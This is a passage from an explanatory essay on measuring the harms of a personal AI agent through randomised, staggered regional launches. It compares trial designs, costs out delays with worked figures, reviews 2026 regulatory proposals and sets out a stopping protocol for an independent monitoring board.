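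The platform's records cover how quickly a chat ended and whether the customer came back, but not whether the customer later disputed the payment with a bank, complained to a consumer agency or lost money by following a wrong answer. Some of these harms would also take longer than 17 days to appear. If a customer the AI had failed to help came back and reached a worker in the control group, the extra work would have made the control group look worse.

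### Which harms each design can find

A user-level trial compares people who live in the same region, so it misses any harm that affects both groups equally. A regional launch can detect such harm if it is large enough.

| Effect of the agent | User-level trial | Regional launch |
|---|---|---|
| It pays fake shops | Detects fairly small increases | Detects only large increases, unless uptake is high |
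| It makes wrong bookings or purchases | Detects them if users report them or the company records them | Rarely, because few public records exist |
| Offenders use it against people in their own region | Misses most of it | Included in the estimate |
| Offenders use it against people in every region | Misses it | Misses it |
| Banks tighten checks for everyone in the region | Misses it | Included in the estimate |
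| It very rarely causes a huge loss | Needs investigation of individual cases | Needs investigation of individual cases |

Combining the two designs can show how much the agent harms people who don't have it. Suppose people in all 12 regions can join a waiting list. Monthly fraud reports per 100,000 people are 60 among those who received the agent in the launched regions, 45 in the holdout group in those regions, and 42 among people on the list in the other regions. Using the agent then adds 60 − 45 = 15 reports, and living in a launched region adds 45 − 42 = 3, even for people without the agent.

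The smaller figure can account for more of the harm. If 2% of adults use the agent and the increase of 3 reports per 100,000 applies equally to all adults, use of the agent adds 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 reports per 100,000 adults, while the effect on everyone adds 3. A user-level trial would miss the effect on everyone, which is about 90% of the harm. But the figure of 3 comes from comparing only 12 regions, so it would be much harder to distinguish from noise than the figure of 15.

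### Objections to a planned launch

A staggered launch makes some people wait for a useful product. Companies already make regions wait, and choosing their order at random doesn't lengthen the delay. But four-month gaps would lengthen it, since Muse reached all four of its launch regions within 90 days. In the example, four regions wait four months and four wait eight, a total of 48 region-months. If a harmless agent is worth $5 million a month to each region's users, the wait costs them $240 million in total.

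Suppose instead that the agent is harmful and costs each region a net $20 million a month. If it launched everywhere at once and nobody noticed the harm for a year, the cost would be 12 regions × 12 months × $20 million = $2.88 billion. Stopping after the first wave would limit the cost to 4 regions × 4 months × $20 million = $320 million, a saving of $2.56 billion. On these invented figures, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is harmful is above 240 / (240 + 2,560), or about 9%. This estimate depends heavily on how long the harm would otherwise go unnoticed.

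Another objection is that people in the first regions bear the risk for everyone else. Some region has to go first in any staggered launch, and a lottery at least prevents a company from always choosing the places with the weakest consumer protection. Although users can consent to the risk, non-users who might become victims can't, and no launch design fully solves this. The company could compensate victims in the early regions, but compensation encourages reporting, as bank refunds do, so it should offer the same compensation to people in the holdout group and the waiting regions.

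Companies may also suppress bad results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance. The interviews covered 16 studies, and the researchers running three of them did not expect to publish because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee said that contracts can guarantee the right to publish, but getting such a contract depends on the researchers' bargaining power. A regulator could make publication a condition of the launch. Registering the analysis beforehand also makes it obvious when a planned result is missing.

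The most difficult objection is that AI models change before the results arrive. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an account of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Four new frontier models launched during the trial. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also warned that developers can change a model without announcing it. One had noticed a model refusing more requests than before, although its name had not changed.

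The company can reduce this problem by updating the agent only on launch dates, so that each gap between launches tests only one version. If it has to fix a security flaw sooner, it should update all the launched regions at once. As Paskov and colleagues explain, a change that affects all users equally can leave the comparison valid, but the study then measures the effect of a changing product.

Even so, a result may describe a version that the company has already replaced. The METR account proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This works only if a company can withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards afterwards, which it can do with an agent that runs on its own servers but not with a downloadable one. Keeping a small holdout group after the last wave would show whether later updates make the agent more harmful.

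### Existing rules and proposals

As of December 2026, no law or regulator appears to require companies to release AI products in a random order, or in phases designed to measure harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contains the closest proposal. In its economic model, developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and a regulator can't observe what developers believe, so taxes on expected harm don't produce the best outcome. Instead, the regulator either allows a release or requires a test with a limited number of users, whose results determine whether the product can launch more widely.

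In the model, the chance that a test with μ users provides information is

(μ / κ)^α, with α below 1,

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something. If α is 0.5, a test with a quarter of that number has a 50% chance of success. The model doesn't specify how the test reveals harm, so it doesn't require random selection or a comparison group. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of such a test. But because Anthropic chose the organisations that got access, comparing them with others would not give a reliable estimate of harm.

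Other proposals are less specific. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that field tests of AI may begin with limited, controlled trials and then expand, as drug trials do. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called phased launches a missed opportunity because companies often release products in stages and could coordinate with researchers at little cost.

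On 30 October 2026, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four British regulators, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), the regulators expect companies to assess risks such as fraud before launch and to stay in contact with them afterwards. The article mentions no requirement for a phased or randomised launch.

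A licence could be a way to introduce one. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the four, has warned technology companies that they may need its authorisation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). In 2015 it also pioneered regulatory sandboxes, which let financial firms test products with a limited number of customers. Adding a lottery and a comparison group to such a test would be a small change.

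### A protocol for the launch

A rule for stopping the launch must account for repeated checks. If a board tests the accumulating data at the 5% level every month for four months, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13% even if the agent is harmless. Requiring a p-value below 0.0125 at each check keeps that chance below 5%.

The rule should also stop the company from treating a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety. In the example, the comparison with the holdout group has a standard error of about 9%, so the 95% confidence interval for a harmless agent would typically include increases in users' risk of up to about 18%. A board could therefore reasonably require the study to rule out a 50% increase before the next wave.

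The following protocol uses the numbers from the example, which a real study should adapt to its own data.

1. Choose at least 12 regions or provinces and sort them into groups of three with similar fraud levels, shopping seasons and languages.
2. Ask an independent body, such as a national statistics office, to draw the launch order within each group. Announce each wave only shortly before it begins, so that people have little time to change their behaviour in advance.
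3. Publish the analysis plan before the draw, including the main outcomes, the estimator, the time allowed for late reports and the smallest harm that would matter.
4. Collect the minimum dataset for every region, starting at least a year before the first wave.
5. Give the agent to a random 90% of people who sign up in each launched region. Open a waiting list in the other regions.
6. Leave four months between waves, and change the model, features, safeguards and price only on launch dates. Make urgent security fixes in all launched regions at once and record them.
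7. Give an independent board monthly data and the authority to stop the launch. It should follow these rules:
   - Stop new sign-ups and postpone the next wave if users have more fraud than the holdout group, with a p-value below 0.0125, or if investigators trace a severe loss to a fault that could recur.
   - Postpone the next wave if, after four months, fraud has risen more in the launched regions than in the waiting ones, with a p-value below 0.05.
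   - Withdraw the agent if the increase among users is significant and larger than 50%. Restore access only after the company has fixed the cause and tested the new version on a small random group.
   - Start the next wave only if neither of the first two rules applies and the 95% confidence interval excludes a 50% rise in users' risk. If the interval is too wide, extend the gap.
8. Keep a small holdout group for at least six months after the last wave.
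9. Publish every registered result and the average for each region, including when the board has stopped the launch.
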